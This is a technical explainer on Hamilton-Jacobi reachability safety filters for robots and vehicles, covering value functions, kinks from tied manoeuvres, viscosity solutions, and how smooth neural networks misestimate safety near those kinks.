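# Why neural networks misrepresent the sharp boundaries of learned safety filters

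## What a safety filter computes

A safety filter sits between an autonomous system's decision-making and its motors. It passes the intended action through unchanged if the system can still be kept safe afterwards, and otherwise substitutes a safer one. The appeal is that with a perfect filter, engineers could design the task software without considering safety, and the filter without considering the task, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out in *The Safety Filter*, a review of the field.

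A safety filter needs more than a list of forbidden states. An action can break no rule now and still lead to a state from which every later action ends in failure, which *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes as the fundamental problem behind safety-critical control. So the filter must distinguish states that are still recoverable from those that are not. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, does this with a function that assigns each state a number whose sign shows which kind it is. For small systems, a computer can calculate this function almost exactly. For larger ones, engineers train neural networks to approximate it, but networks reproduce its sharp creases badly, and some of those creases lie right at the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states.

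### A car and a wall

The *state* of a system, x, is the set of variables that suffices to predict what happens next. For a car driving straight at a wall, these are the gap to the wall and the speed towards it. The *control*, u, is what the driver or the software can choose at each moment, such as an acceleration between −5 and +5 m/s². The *disturbance*, d, covers what neither of them chooses, such as wind, worn brakes or errors in the model. The *failure set* contains the states that must never occur, which for the car are those with a gap of zero or less.

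A *safety margin function*, ℓ(x), is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, ℓ can be the gap in metres. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated race car with five state variables (two for position, plus heading, speed and turn rate). There, ℓ is the smallest of the car's distances from the track edge and from the limits on speed and turn rate. Mixing metres with metres per second is harmless here because only the sign of ℓ determines what counts as failure.

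ℓ alone is a poor measure of danger. A car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. With 30 metres left, ℓ is 30, which looks safe, but a crash is already certain.

The *safety value function*, V, looks ahead. V(x) is the smallest margin the system will meet from now on if the controller acts as well as possible, or in symbols

V(x) = max over all control sequences of ( min over future times of ℓ )

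For a car heading towards the wall, the best plan is to brake fully at once, so V equals the gap minus the stopping distance. At 20 m/s the stopping distance is 40 metres, so V is +20 metres when the gap is 60 metres, zero when it is 40, and −10 when it is 30.

V also depends on how far ahead one looks. The car 30 metres out, braking fully, covers 17.5 metres in the first second, so V is +12.5 over a one-second horizon. It hits the wall at two seconds. Over a four-second horizon, long enough for the car to stop if the wall weren't there, V is −10, and it stays at −10 for longer horizons. V settles like this in many safety problems (the race car of Wang and colleagues needed a horizon of five seconds), and a filter normally uses the settled function.

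The *safe set* is the set of states where V is positive, and the surface V = 0 is its boundary. Everything else is the *backward reachable tube*: the states from which the system cannot avoid failure within the horizon. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes this tube from a backward reachable *set*, which depends only on where the system is at the final instant. Under seven seconds of constant −5 m/s², the equations of motion take the doomed car through the wall, to a stop, and back out to 12.5 metres clear of it, so a check of the final instant alone would pass its starting state as safe.

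The calculation deliberately assumes the worst disturbance. If a wet road can take up to 1 m/s² off the braking, V is computed as if it always does, and the point of no return at 20 m/s moves from 40 metres to 50. Formally, this is a game in which the controller maximises the worst margin and the disturbance minimises it, with the disturbance allowed to respond to each control choice. Wind does not actually react to a pilot, but Bansal and colleagues explain that one possible wind will happen to be the worst for whatever the pilot does, and a guarantee has to cover it. In their example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart, they treat the second aircraft as the disturbance.

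The literature has no agreed sign convention. In this report, V is positive at safe states and the controller maximises it. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite convention, in which a positive ℓ marks a violation and V is the largest future value of ℓ. "False positive" can therefore mean a missed danger in one paper and a needless alarm in another. The term "false-safe", meaning an unsafe state that the filter classifies as safe, avoids this ambiguity.

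### From one step to an equation

Taken literally, the definition of V requires a search through every possible control sequence. Dynamic programming gets around this with a simple observation. The worst margin of a journey is either the margin right now or the worst margin of the rest of the journey, whichever is smaller. Nothing can change the margin right now, and the best the controller can do about the rest is to pick the action that leads to the best next state. Therefore

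V(x) = min( ℓ(x), max over u of V(x⁺) )

where x⁺ is the state one time step after taking action u in state x. (With a disturbance, "max over u" becomes "max over u of the min over d".) To compute V, start from V = ℓ, which is correct when no time remains, and apply the rule repeatedly until the numbers stop changing.

We can check this with the car, using a time step of one second, a gap of 60 metres and a speed of 20 m/s. Full braking leads to a gap of 42.5 metres at 15 m/s, where V is 20. Coasting leads to 40 metres at 20 m/s, where V is zero, so one second of coasting uses up the whole margin. Full acceleration leads to 37.5 metres at 25 m/s, where V is −25. The largest of these values is 20, which is smaller than the current ℓ of 60, so V = 20, as before.

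Physical systems move continuously, though, and Hsu and colleagues warn that safety at each time step doesn't by itself guarantee safety in between. So let the step shrink to a very short time δ, and write V(x, t) for the value with time t remaining. Over the step, V changes by about δ × (−∂V/∂t + ∇V · f(x, u)). Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V, the gradient, lists how fast V changes with each state variable. Put this into the recursion and subtract V(x, t) from both sides. The factor δ then drops out, since multiplying one of two terms by a positive number doesn't affect whether the smaller of them is zero. What remains is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation in the form of a *variational inequality*:

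min( −∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) ) = 0, with V(x, 0) = ℓ(x)

H(x, ∇V) = max over u of ∇V · f(x, u)

H is the *Hamiltonian*, the fastest rate at which any available action can raise V. If there is a disturbance d, H takes the minimum over d inside the maximum over actions u. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) uses the same equation with clock time instead of time remaining, which changes −∂V/∂t to +∂V/∂t.

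Both terms must be nonnegative, and at least one must be zero at every state. The term ℓ − V keeps V at or below the present margin, which rules out driving through the wall and back. The other term applies when the smallest margin is still to come. For the approaching car at speed v, the settled V has gradient (1, −v/5) and the state changes at the rate (−v, u), so the product is −v − (v/5)u. Its maximum over the allowed accelerations is zero, at u = −5, so full braking holds V steady and every other action lowers it.

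This derivation assumed that V has a gradient. Wang and colleagues note that the finite-horizon V is only guaranteed to have a bounded slope, which gives it a gradient almost everywhere. At the exceptions, called *kinks*, the equation has to be interpreted in a generalised sense, and the true V is its *viscosity solution*. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (2014) proved a corresponding result for moving obstacles and goals that requires no additional computation.

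### When to intervene, and how

Hsu and colleagues divide the work of every safety filter into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring uses the value of V to determine when the filter intervenes, and intervention uses the gradient of V to determine which action the filter takes.

The simplest design is the *least-restrictive filter*. While V(x) is above zero, it allows the intended action. Once V(x) reaches zero, it applies the action that maximises ∇V · f(x, u), which is also the action that attains the maximum in the Hamiltonian. A discrete-time version evaluates V at the state the intended action would lead to, and overrides the action if that value is negative. For the car at 20 m/s, the filter does not intervene until the gap shrinks to 40 metres, and then it brakes fully.

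In practice the threshold should be somewhat above zero. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Borquez, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which a blimp with a least-restrictive filter flew among spherical obstacles and slightly penetrated them. Because the computation used a finite grid and finite time steps, the filter switched to the safe controller when V was already a little below zero. The paper's experiments on a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot, used a nonzero threshold.

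An error in V changes when the filter intervenes. If the computed V for the car is 5 metres too high, the filter doesn't brake until the gap is 35 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s. If V is 5 metres too low, the filter brakes at 45 metres and the car stops early. Wang and colleagues treat the first kind of error as worse, because calling an unsafe state safe can directly compromise safety, while calling a safe state unsafe only makes the system more cautious than necessary.

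For Wang and colleagues' race car, the override always applies full acceleration or full deceleration and sets the steering command to one of its two limits. The signs of two components of the gradient determine which. An error in the gradient therefore doesn't change the override unless it flips one of these signs, in which case the car gets the opposite of the correct command.

All-or-nothing switching also makes motion jerky, especially when the task software keeps steering the system towards the boundary. Smooth filters correct the action gradually. The version that Borquez and colleagues recommend picks the action closest to the intended one that satisfies ∇V · f(x, u, d) ≥ −γV under the worst disturbance. V can therefore fall no faster than γV, a limit that shrinks to zero as V does. The constant γ sets how early the correction starts. A filter of this kind uses the gradient all the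 time, not only at the boundary.

### Why grids run out

The classical way to compute V is to lay a grid over the state space, store one number at each grid point and step the equation forward in time. Wang and colleagues note that this method can be trusted because suitable schemes of this type provably converge to the viscosity solution as the grid gets finer. But the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points along each axis, n state variables need 100ⁿ points. The table assumes four bytes per value and a computer that updates a billion points per second.

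| State variables | Grid points | Storage | Time for one pass over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 4 megabytes | 1 millisecond |
| 6 | 10¹² | 4 terabytes | 17 minutes |
| 13 | 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ bytes | 3 billion years |

A full solution takes many passes over the grid. A finer grid has more points and requires smaller time steps, so halving the spacing in six dimensions multiplies the work by 128. This exponential growth with the number of dimensions is called the *curse of dimensionality*.

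A standard model of a quadrotor drone needs 13 variables. *Contract2Reach* (2026) lists them: three for position, four for orientation, three for velocity and three for angular velocity. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a 13-variable quadrotor for the seemingly simple task of avoiding a single cylinder.

In practice, researchers use fewer grid points where they can. Borquez and colleagues solved the four-variable blimp problem on a grid of 81 × 81 × 41 × 21 points, about 5.6 million in total. Wang and colleagues used about 159 million points for the five-variable race car, with only 13 along the speed axis. In 2020, Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five variables and noted that attempts at seven used grids so coarse that numerical errors accumulated quickly. Wang and colleagues now put the limit at six on standard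 hardware.

Beyond that limit, there is also no grid solution to check a learned filter against. Wang and colleagues could report false-safe rates for the five-variable car because they had a grid solution, but they had none for a seven-variable racing car and reported no such rates for it. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) dropped five comparison methods from a test on a ten-variable quadrotor because those methods depend on true values from a grid.

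### Two neural substitutes

One way to avoid the grid is to use a *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN, which takes a state and a time as input and returns an estimate of V. Software can differentiate the network at any point, so it can insert the estimate and its derivatives into the variational inequality and measure the *residual*, the amount by which the equation fails to hold there. Training then shrinks the residual at randomly sampled points. Bansal and Tomlin introduced this approach to safety value functions with DeepReach, which needs no examples of correct values beyond the known V = ℓ at zero time remaining. They demonstrated it on a nine-variable problem of several vehicles avoiding collision and a ten-variable problem of driving through a narrow passage. For a six-variable rocket-landing problem, Borquez and colleagues trained a DeepReach network with three hidden layers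 of 512 units in about two hours on one graphics card. Such a network has under a million adjustable numbers, compared with a trillion points for the grid in the table.

The other way is reinforcement learning, which starts from the recursion instead of the differential equation. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach. The learner needs no formula for the dynamics, only a simulator or a physical robot that returns the next state after each action. Often, one network (the critic) estimates the value of taking a given action in a given state, and a second (the actor) learns to choose the action with the highest estimated value. Repeatedly applying the plain recursion may not converge to a single answer, so these methods usually train on a discounted version of it. Reinforcement learning can handle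 much more complex machines. Chen and colleagues used a variant to learn safety values for a Unitree G1 humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom, although those values are for one given walking controller, not the best possible one. Hsu and colleagues caution that filters built on neural critics can be useful in practice but come with no guarantees.

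## Where the kinks come from

V is a maximum over control sequences of a minimum over future times, and either operation can produce a kink even when the functions it compares are smooth. For example, the maximum of the lines x and −x is |x| and their minimum is −|x|, and both have a kink at zero. *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (Jimenez, Tejerina-Pérez et al., 2026) calls the first shape a *valley* and the second a *peak*. The names describe only how the slope changes across the kink, so V can still rise or fall along the floor of a valley.

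Smooth dynamics therefore don't guarantee a smooth V. Roughly, V has a gradient at a state if there is a single best manoeuvre with a single worst moment, and both change gradually from state to state. V has a valley-shaped kink where the best manoeuvre changes abruptly, because the controller gets the larger of two values. It has a peak-shaped kink where the worst moment changes abruptly, because V is the smaller of two margins. The remaining source of kinks is ℓ, which can have corners regardless of the dynamics.

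### Corners in the margin function

With no time remaining, V equals ℓ, so every corner in ℓ is a kink in V. Corners are common because engineers usually build ℓ out of simpler pieces. If a vehicle must respect several limits at once, as in the race car example of Wang and colleagues, ℓ is the smallest of several margins and has peaks where two margins tie. Rectangles are described with a maximum instead, which produces valleys. For a rocket's landing zone 40 units wide and 20 high, Borquez and colleagues use max(|y| − 20, z − 20, −z), and the same formula would work for a rectangular obstacle. A quadrotor problem in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) combines the distance to a gate with limits on velocity, so its safety boundary has many corners.

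An engineer can often avoid these corners by replacing ℓ with a smooth function that has the same sign everywhere. Only the sign of ℓ matters for failure, so the safe set stays the same even though the values of V change. If a kink remains after this smoothing, as it does in the next two examples, it doesn't come from ℓ.

### Two ways round an obstacle

A vehicle moves forward at a fixed speed towards a thin barrier that blocks part of the road, and it can move sideways at up to 1 m/s. Let y be the vehicle's lateral position relative to the middle of the barrier, r the barrier's half-width, and τ the time until the vehicle reaches the barrier. The vehicle can hit the barrier only when τ = 0, so the only margin that matters is |y| − r at that moment. In *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) call this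 kind of problem a terminal-set task.

Moving left all the way takes the vehicle to y + τ, and moving right takes it to y − τ. The better choice is to move further towards the side it is already on, so

V = |y| + τ − r

Suppose the barrier has a half-width of 1 metre and the vehicle is 0.2 metres left of centre with 0.9 seconds to go. If the vehicle moves left, it clears the edge by 0.1 metres, but if it moves right, it ends up 0.3 metres inside the edge and crashes.

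V has a valley along y = 0, where the two dodges are equally good. From there, both work if more than one second remains and both fail if less remains. In the plane of τ and y, the unsafe states form a triangle with its base on the barrier and its tip at τ = r, y = 0. The valley meets the surface V = 0 only at that tip, which marks the last moment either dodge works from y = 0.

Just off the centre line, there is a period when only one steering direction avoids the barrier. It lasts from τ = r + |y| to τ = r − |y|. At 0.2 metres off centre, that is from 1.2 to 0.8 seconds before the barrier. If a filter places the vehicle on the wrong side of the valley during this period and keeps to that choice, it steers a safe vehicle into the barrier.

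The margin |y| − r has a corner of its own at y = 0, so it might seem to be the culprit. Replace it with (y² − r²)/(2r), which is smooth and has the same sign everywhere. The value function becomes

V = ((|y| + τ)² − r²)/(2r)

Its slopes on the two sides of y = 0 are −τ/r and +τ/r. There is no kink at the barrier, but the tie alone produces one as soon as there is any time to manoeuvre. By the tip of the triangle, the slopes are −1 and +1, as before.

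The mathematical literature describes this in terms of *characteristics*, the paths along which the equation carries values from the final time back to earlier states. *Recent progress in generalized Hamiltonian gradient flow* (2026) attributes the loss of smoothness in Hamilton-Jacobi equations to characteristics that cross or focus. In the dodge, the characteristics are the paths of the left and right dodges. Traced backwards from the barrier, the two families of paths collide at the centre line. The kink then persists for all larger τ. *On and beyond propagation of singularities of viscosity solutions* (Cannarsa and Cheng, 2018) surveys how kinks spread once they have formed.

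### Two walls

The second example is a cart on a straight track, so there are no competing ways around an obstacle. The cart has position x and velocity v, and it can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². Control theorists call this system a *double integrator*.

With a single wall at x = 0, the car's rule from the previous section applies. When the car is approaching the wall, the worst moment is when it stops, so V = x − v²/2. Otherwise the worst moment is now, so V = x. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives this rule for a wall on the other side and any braking limit.

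V has no kink at v = 0, although its formula changes there. As the approach speed falls to zero, so does the time needed to stop, and the worst moment moves to the present. The slope of V with respect to v is −v on one side and zero on the other. Both are zero at v = 0, so the slope is continuous and only the curvature jumps.

Now add a second wall at x = L. The value function is

V = min(x − a, L − x − b)

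where a = v²/2 if v is negative, b = v²/2 if v is positive, and each is zero otherwise. The first term is the smallest distance the cart will ever have from the left wall, and the second is the same for the right wall. One plan achieves the best possible value of both: brake fully, then stay put.

Suppose the walls are 8 metres apart and a cart at x = 3 is moving right at 2 m/s. It is 3 metres from the left wall and needs 2 metres to stop, so it will stop 3 metres from the right wall, and the two margins tie. As the starting position moves right past x = 3, the moment of smallest margin switches from the present to two seconds later, when the cart stops. There the gradient of V, listed as its slopes in x and v, jumps from (1, 0) to (−1, −2), and the kink is a peak. Such ties occur all along the curve x = L/2 − v|v|/4, which meets the left wall at (0, √(2L)). For L = 8, the curve passes through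 (4, 0) and (3, 2) and meets the wall at (0, 4).

The margin function here, ℓ = min(x, L − x), also has a peak, at x = 4 for every velocity. The dynamics move the peak in V. For a cart moving right at 2 m/s, that peak is at x = 4 with no time remaining, at x = 3.25 with one second remaining, and at x = 3 with two or more seconds remaining.

Smoothing ℓ doesn't remove this kink either. For example, ℓ = x(L − x)/L is smooth and zero at both walls. When the cart is moving right, the smallest value of ℓ along the braking path is at either the current position or the stopping point, and these two values are equal on the same curve as before. The kink disappears only at v = 0, where the current position is the stopping point.

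### The boundary between manoeuvres and the boundary of the safe set

The claim that kinks lie exactly on the decision boundary is easy to misread because "decision boundary" can mean two things for a safety filter. It can be the boundary between regions of the state space where different manoeuvres or moments determine V, or the boundary between safe and unsafe states. The kinks in both examples lie on the first and touch the second only at isolated points.

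In the corridor, the safe set's edge includes the left wall, x = 0, for carts moving away from it at 0 to 4 m/s, and the parabola x = 8 − v²/2, where a cart moving right has just enough room to stop. The other half of the edge is the mirror image. The pieces join smoothly at (0, 0) and (8, 0), so the edge is smooth except at its corners, (0, 4) and (8, −4). The kink runs through the interior from one corner to the other. It passes through the safest state in the corridor, (4, 0), where the cart is at rest halfway between the walls and V reaches its maximum of 4 metres.

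One would expect this from counting dimensions. *Singularities of solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations* (2021) describes a theorem that the kinks of a semiconcave function (defined below) of n variables lie on surfaces of dimension n − 1, apart from a negligible remainder. The surface V = 0 normally has dimension n − 1 too, and two such surfaces typically cross in a set of dimension n − 2. In the corridor, this set consists of points, and for the race car, which has five variables, it would be a three-dimensional set inside a four-dimensional boundary.

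A kink in V requires its gradient to jump, so a change in the best action doesn't always produce one. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) uses the fact that for many robots the Hamiltonian reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of allowed actions. This happens when the controls enter the dynamics linearly and the set has flat sides. As with the race car's override, the best action can then switch from one limit to the other when a component of the gradient changes sign. If that component passes gradually through zero, the best action jumps while V stays smooth.

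A filter must also treat peaks and valleys differently. At a valley, V changes at the larger of the two rates given by the neighbouring gradients, so an action only has to work for one side. At a peak, V changes at the smaller rate, so the action has to work for both sides. The corridor's corner (0, 4) is a peak. The gradient on its left is (1, 0), which allows any acceleration. The gradient on its right is (−1, −4), so the cart must brake fully to keep V from falling, and it comes to rest just touching the far wall. A filter that used only the left-hand gradient would allow the cart to accelerate.

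The corners matter despite their small size. In *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) construct a set for the double integrator that some trajectories inevitably leave through two points where its edge isn't smooth. They warn that, more generally, the condition for staying inside such a set can hold almost everywhere on its edge and still fail at the remaining points.

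Choi and colleagues also note that the edge of the largest safe set may not be smooth. This is a problem for *control barrier functions*, a popular alternative to V, because their standard definition requires a continuous gradient and a smooth safe-set edge. The corridor's full safe set has two corners, so it can't be the safe set of any such function. One of Choi and colleagues' smooth alternatives replaces parts of the edge with circular arcs. In a corridor 8 metres wide, that set contains no speeds above 3 m/s, whereas the full safe set contains speeds up to 4 m/s.

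### When V jumps instead

V is still continuous at a kink, as it normally is over a finite horizon. Hirsch and colleagues prove that a finite-horizon V is continuous whenever the score it optimises is a continuous function of the trajectory, even with a disturbance working against the controller. Wang and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not extend to an infinite horizon.

A leaning pole shows why. Let x be its tilt in suitable units. The tilt changes at the rate x + u, where the motor can supply any u between −1 and 1, and the pole counts as fallen once |x| reaches 3. Let ℓ be 3 − |x|, with a floor of −1. If |x| is at most 1, the motor can hold the pole where it is, so V = 3 − |x|, which is at least 2. If |x| is even slightly more than 1, the motor is too weak to keep the pole from eventually falling, so over an infinite horizon V = −1. V therefore jumps from 2 to −1 at the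 edge of the safe set, and no state has V = 0.

With a finite horizon of T seconds, V has a steep slope instead of a jump. Just beyond a tilt of 1, V = 2 − (x − 1)eᵀ. For a five-second horizon, the slope is about −148 and V crosses zero at a tilt of 1.013. Each additional second makes the slope about 2.7 times as steep. V is continuous for every finite horizon, but in this problem its limit as T grows is discontinuous.

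A common remedy is to *discount* the future by multiplying later margins by a factor that shrinks with time. For problems that combine reaching a goal with avoiding failure, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) shows that discounting bounds the slope of the value function and makes it the only viscosity solution of its equation. But Choi and colleagues note that in the basic discounted version, V is zero throughout the safe set, because the controller can keep the margin positive while the discount shrinks it towards zero. With a factor of e⁻ᵗ after t seconds, V for the pole no longer jumps, but it is zero up to a tilt of 1, so it has no gradient inside the safe set. Beyond that tilt, it falls along the line −(x − 1)/3.

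V can also jump if a problem forbids certain trajectories instead of giving them a low score. Suppose the cart in the corridor earns points for reaching a goal, and any trajectory that hits a wall is inadmissible. A cart that cannot stop in time has no admissible trajectory, so its value is minus infinity by convention, while a slightly slower cart may have a finite value. *Reach-Avoid Differential Games Based on Invariant Generation* (2018) explains that proofs of convergence for numerical methods usually need a continuous solution. It also describes earlier work that modified the equation to avoid the extra assumptions needed for continuity. The safety value function in the previous section avoids this problem over finite horizons, because a trajectory that hits a wall gets a zero or negative margin.

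### Which kinks the equation permits

At a kink V has no gradient, so the Hamilton-Jacobi equation cannot be applied there. Requiring the equation to hold only away from kinks would allow wrong solutions. Suppose the vehicle in the dodge example had to get back to the centre line, so that its final score was −|y|. The function τ − |y| equals this score at τ = 0. It also satisfies the equation away from y = 0, because the equation here requires the slope in τ to equal the size of the slope in y, and both are 1. But with two seconds to go, the function equals 2 at the centre line, and no vehicle can achieve a final score above zero.

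*Viscosity solutions* rule out this function by testing the kinks with smooth functions. Take any smooth function φ that touches V at one point and stays above V nearby, or touches it and stays below. At that point, φ has a gradient even if V doesn't, so put φ's derivatives into the equation. V is a viscosity solution if it starts from V = ℓ and

- min( −∂φ/∂t + H(x, ∇φ), ℓ − V ) ≥ 0 wherever φ touches V from above,
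- min( −∂φ/∂t + H(x, ∇φ), ℓ − V ) ≤ 0 wherever φ touches V from below.

*Contract2Reach* gives these signs for this form of the equation. Where V has a gradient, φ must have the same gradient, and the two conditions together reduce to the ordinary equation. At a kink, only one condition applies, because a smooth function can touch a sharp peak only from above and a sharp valley only from below.

The false solution τ − |y| has a peak at y = 0. A function touching it from above there can have slope 0 in y and slope 1 in τ. Only the final margin counts in the dodge example, so there is no ℓ − V term and the quantity to check is −1 + |slope in y|. The condition for touching from above requires this quantity to be at least zero, but here it is −1, so the false solution fails the condition at its peak.

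The valley in the true dodge solution, |y| + τ − r, passes the test. A function touching it from below also rises at a rate of 1 in τ, and its slope in y is between −1 and 1. The same quantity is then between −1 and 0, which satisfies the condition for touching from below.

The peak in the corridor also passes. At x = 3 and v = 2, a function touching V from above can have any gradient between (1, 0) and (−1, −2), and the Hamiltonian for these gradients ranges from 2 to 0. V equals ℓ there, so the smaller of the two terms is always zero. The peak is allowed because V equals the present margin on its left side, where the first term of the equation doesn't have to be zero.

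*Semiconcavity* is a simpler condition that refers only to the shape of the function. A function V is semiconcave if, on each bounded region away from the edge of its domain, there is a constant C such that

V(z + h) − 2V(z) + V(z − h) ≤ C‖h‖²

for all points z and steps h that stay in the region. This limits how sharply V can curve upwards and places no limit on downward curvature. At the peak of −|z| the left-hand side is −2|h|, so the condition holds. At the valley of |z| it is +2|h|, which exceeds Ch² for small enough h, whatever C is. Semiconcave functions can therefore have peaks but no valleys. The reversed inequality, V(z + h) − 2V(z) + V(z − h) ≥ −C‖h‖², defines *semiconvex* functions, which can have valleys but no peaks.

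*Recent progress in generalized Hamiltonian gradient flow* describes local semiconcavity as the best smoothness one can expect from viscosity solutions in the usual setting, where a single player minimises a cost. Jimenez and colleagues explain that, under suitable conditions, semiconcavity distinguishes the true solution from other functions that satisfy the equation almost everywhere. If the player instead maximises a smooth final score, the signs flip and the corresponding condition is semiconvexity.

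A safety value function need not be semiconcave or semiconvex, because maximising over the controller's actions creates valleys and taking the minimum over time creates peaks. The dodge solution isn't semiconcave and the corridor solution isn't semiconvex, so a one-sided bound on curvature would rule out one of these two correct solutions.

### What changes with an adversary

A disturbance adds a second player to the problem, and two of that player's choices can be equally good. Jimenez and colleagues study a pursuer and an evader on a circle of circumference 2. The pursuer moves at speed 1.2 and the evader at speed 1, and the pursuer wins by getting within 0.08. V is the time the evader can survive, capped at the time remaining, τ. This gives V = min(τ, (d − 0.08)/0.2), where d is the shorter distance between them around the circle.

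When the two players are on opposite sides of the circle, the pursuer can go either way round, and the evader survives for 4.6 seconds if enough time remains. If the evader starts slightly to either side of that point, one route is shorter and the pursuer takes it, so V has a peak at that point. A tie between the opponent's options gives a peak because the opponent picks the lower of the two values, whereas the tie in the dodge was between the controller's own options and gave a valley.

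Hirsch and colleagues allow the disturbance to use only *non-anticipative strategies*, which means it cannot react to what the controller will do later. If two control signals are identical up to some moment, the disturbance's responses to them must also be identical up to that moment.

The Hamiltonian changes too. With the controller alone, H is a maximum of functions that are linear in the gradient, which makes it convex. With the disturbance's minimum inside that maximum, H may be neither convex nor concave. For example, let the controller move y and the wind move z, each at up to 1 m/s, and let the final score be y² − z², which is perfectly smooth. Both players move away from zero, so

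V = (|y| + τ)² − (|z| + τ)²

This function has a valley along y = 0, where the controller's options tie, and a peak along z = 0, where the wind's options tie.

This mixture does not arise in the pursuit game when it is written in terms of the players' relative position, which is all that matters. Because the pursuer is faster, the game reduces to one in which a single minimising player closes the gap at speed 0.2, and its V is semiconcave. But in the players' separate coordinates, the same game has a Hamiltonian that is neither convex nor concave, and Jimenez and colleagues note that no one-sided condition of this kind exists for such equations. The definition by touching functions still applies, and Hirsch and colleagues prove that it determines V uniquely even when the targets and obstacles move.

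## What a smooth network does to a kink

A network can misrepresent a kink even if its training data contain only correct values of V. Nobody has those values in high dimensions, but suppose for now that we do and the network only has to fit them.

A neural network repeatedly takes weighted sums of its inputs and passes each one through a fixed curve, the *activation function*. Common choices are tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1), sine, and ReLU (max(0, z)). Tanh and sine have no corners, so a network built from them has none either and must round off any sharp turn in V. A tanh network needs large weights to keep the rounded part short. A sine network adds up waves, and the waves that sharpen one corner must cancel elsewhere. If they don't cancel completely, they leave ripples, as in the quadrotor gate example of *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical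 Control*.

ReLU networks can form kinks. For example, two units can represent |y| exactly as max(0, y) + max(0, −y). Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* that ReLU networks can represent every continuous piecewise linear function, and only those functions.

Equation solvers nevertheless tend to use smooth activations, because the Hamilton-Jacobi equation contains the slopes of V as well as its values. The slopes of a ReLU network are constant on each linear piece and jump between pieces. For the cart heading for the left wall of the corridor, V = x − v²/2, so the slope in v is −v. With linear pieces 0.5 m/s wide, a ReLU network can match V to within about 0.03 metres, but its slope is wrong by up to 0.25, which produces a residual of up to 0.25.

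ReLU also makes training on the equation harder. Changing a unit's bias (the constant added to its weighted sum) moves a corner but leaves the network's slopes unchanged at almost every sampled point. The equation's slope terms therefore give the training algorithm no information about which way to move the bias.

Bansal and Tomlin tested this choice by replacing the sine in DeepReach with ReLU, tanh and sigmoid (another S-shaped curve). They trained each version from five random starting points, and the replacements had mean squared errors about ten times as large as sine's. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (2023) also describes sine as performing better than ReLU but being slower to compute.

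### Valleys rise and peaks sink

A simple model of rounding is to replace V at each state with a weighted average over nearby states, where the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve of width σ. In the dodge example, V = |y| + τ − r, and averaging over y changes only the first term. On the centre line, |y| is zero, but its average is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

because the neighbours on both sides have larger values. The floor of the valley therefore rises by 0.8σ.

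With a barrier half-width r of 1 metre and σ = 0.1 metres, the rise is 0.08 metres. On the centre line, the true V reaches zero with 1 second to go, but the rounded V reaches zero with only 0.92 seconds to go. A filter that starts the dodge only when the rounded V reaches zero is therefore 0.08 seconds late, and the vehicle hits the barrier 8 centimetres inside its edge.

The same calculation works for any kink. Let s be the distance from the kink, measured straight across it, and let J be the slope on the far side minus the slope on the near side. Close to the kink, V is a straight line plus (J/2)|s|. Averaging leaves the straight line alone and raises |s| by 0.8σ, so

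change in V at the kink ≈ 0.4Jσ

J is positive at a valley and negative at a peak, so averaging makes the filter overestimate safety at valleys and underestimate it at peaks. In the dodge, J is 2. At the corridor's corner (0, 4), the jump from (1, 0) to (−1, −4) makes J about −4.5. Averaging with σ = 0.1 in both variables therefore lowers V there by about 0.18 metres, and the filter rejects some safe states nearby.

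The effect is much smaller away from kinks, because averaging changes a smooth curve by about σ²/2 times its curvature. For the braking parabola, this change is 0.005 metres. The optimistic errors are therefore largest where the controller has two equally good manoeuvres.

A network fitted by least squares need not follow this rule exactly. The best least-squares parabola for |y| between −1 and 1 is roughly 0.19 + 0.94y², which is 0.19 too high at the kink but 0.08 too low at y = ±0.5. For a peak, −|y|, the errors change sign and the parabola is too high at ±0.5, so a fit can make unsafe states look safe near a peak too. A smooth function can also stay at or below a valley everywhere, as √(y² + w²) − w does for |y|, but least squares doesn't favor such a function because it penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally.

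Raising the intervention threshold by 0.08 metres would correct the dodge filter on the centre line. It would also make the filter intervene 0.08 seconds too early everywhere else, including far from the kink, where the fit was already right.

### A flat slope where the filter has to choose

Rounding the kink also changes the gradient. In the dodge, the true slope of V in y jumps from −1 to +1 at the centre line, and the best steering command jumps with it from one limit to the other, as in a similar example in *Universal Nash Equilibrium Strategies for Differential Games* (2013).

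When the network rounds off the kink, the slope changes gradually from −1 to +1 and is zero on the centre line. Every steering command there gives the same value of ∇V · f, so the rule "choose the action that maximises ∇V · f" has no unique answer. A program that steers by the sign of the slope gets zero and drives straight at the middle of the barrier.

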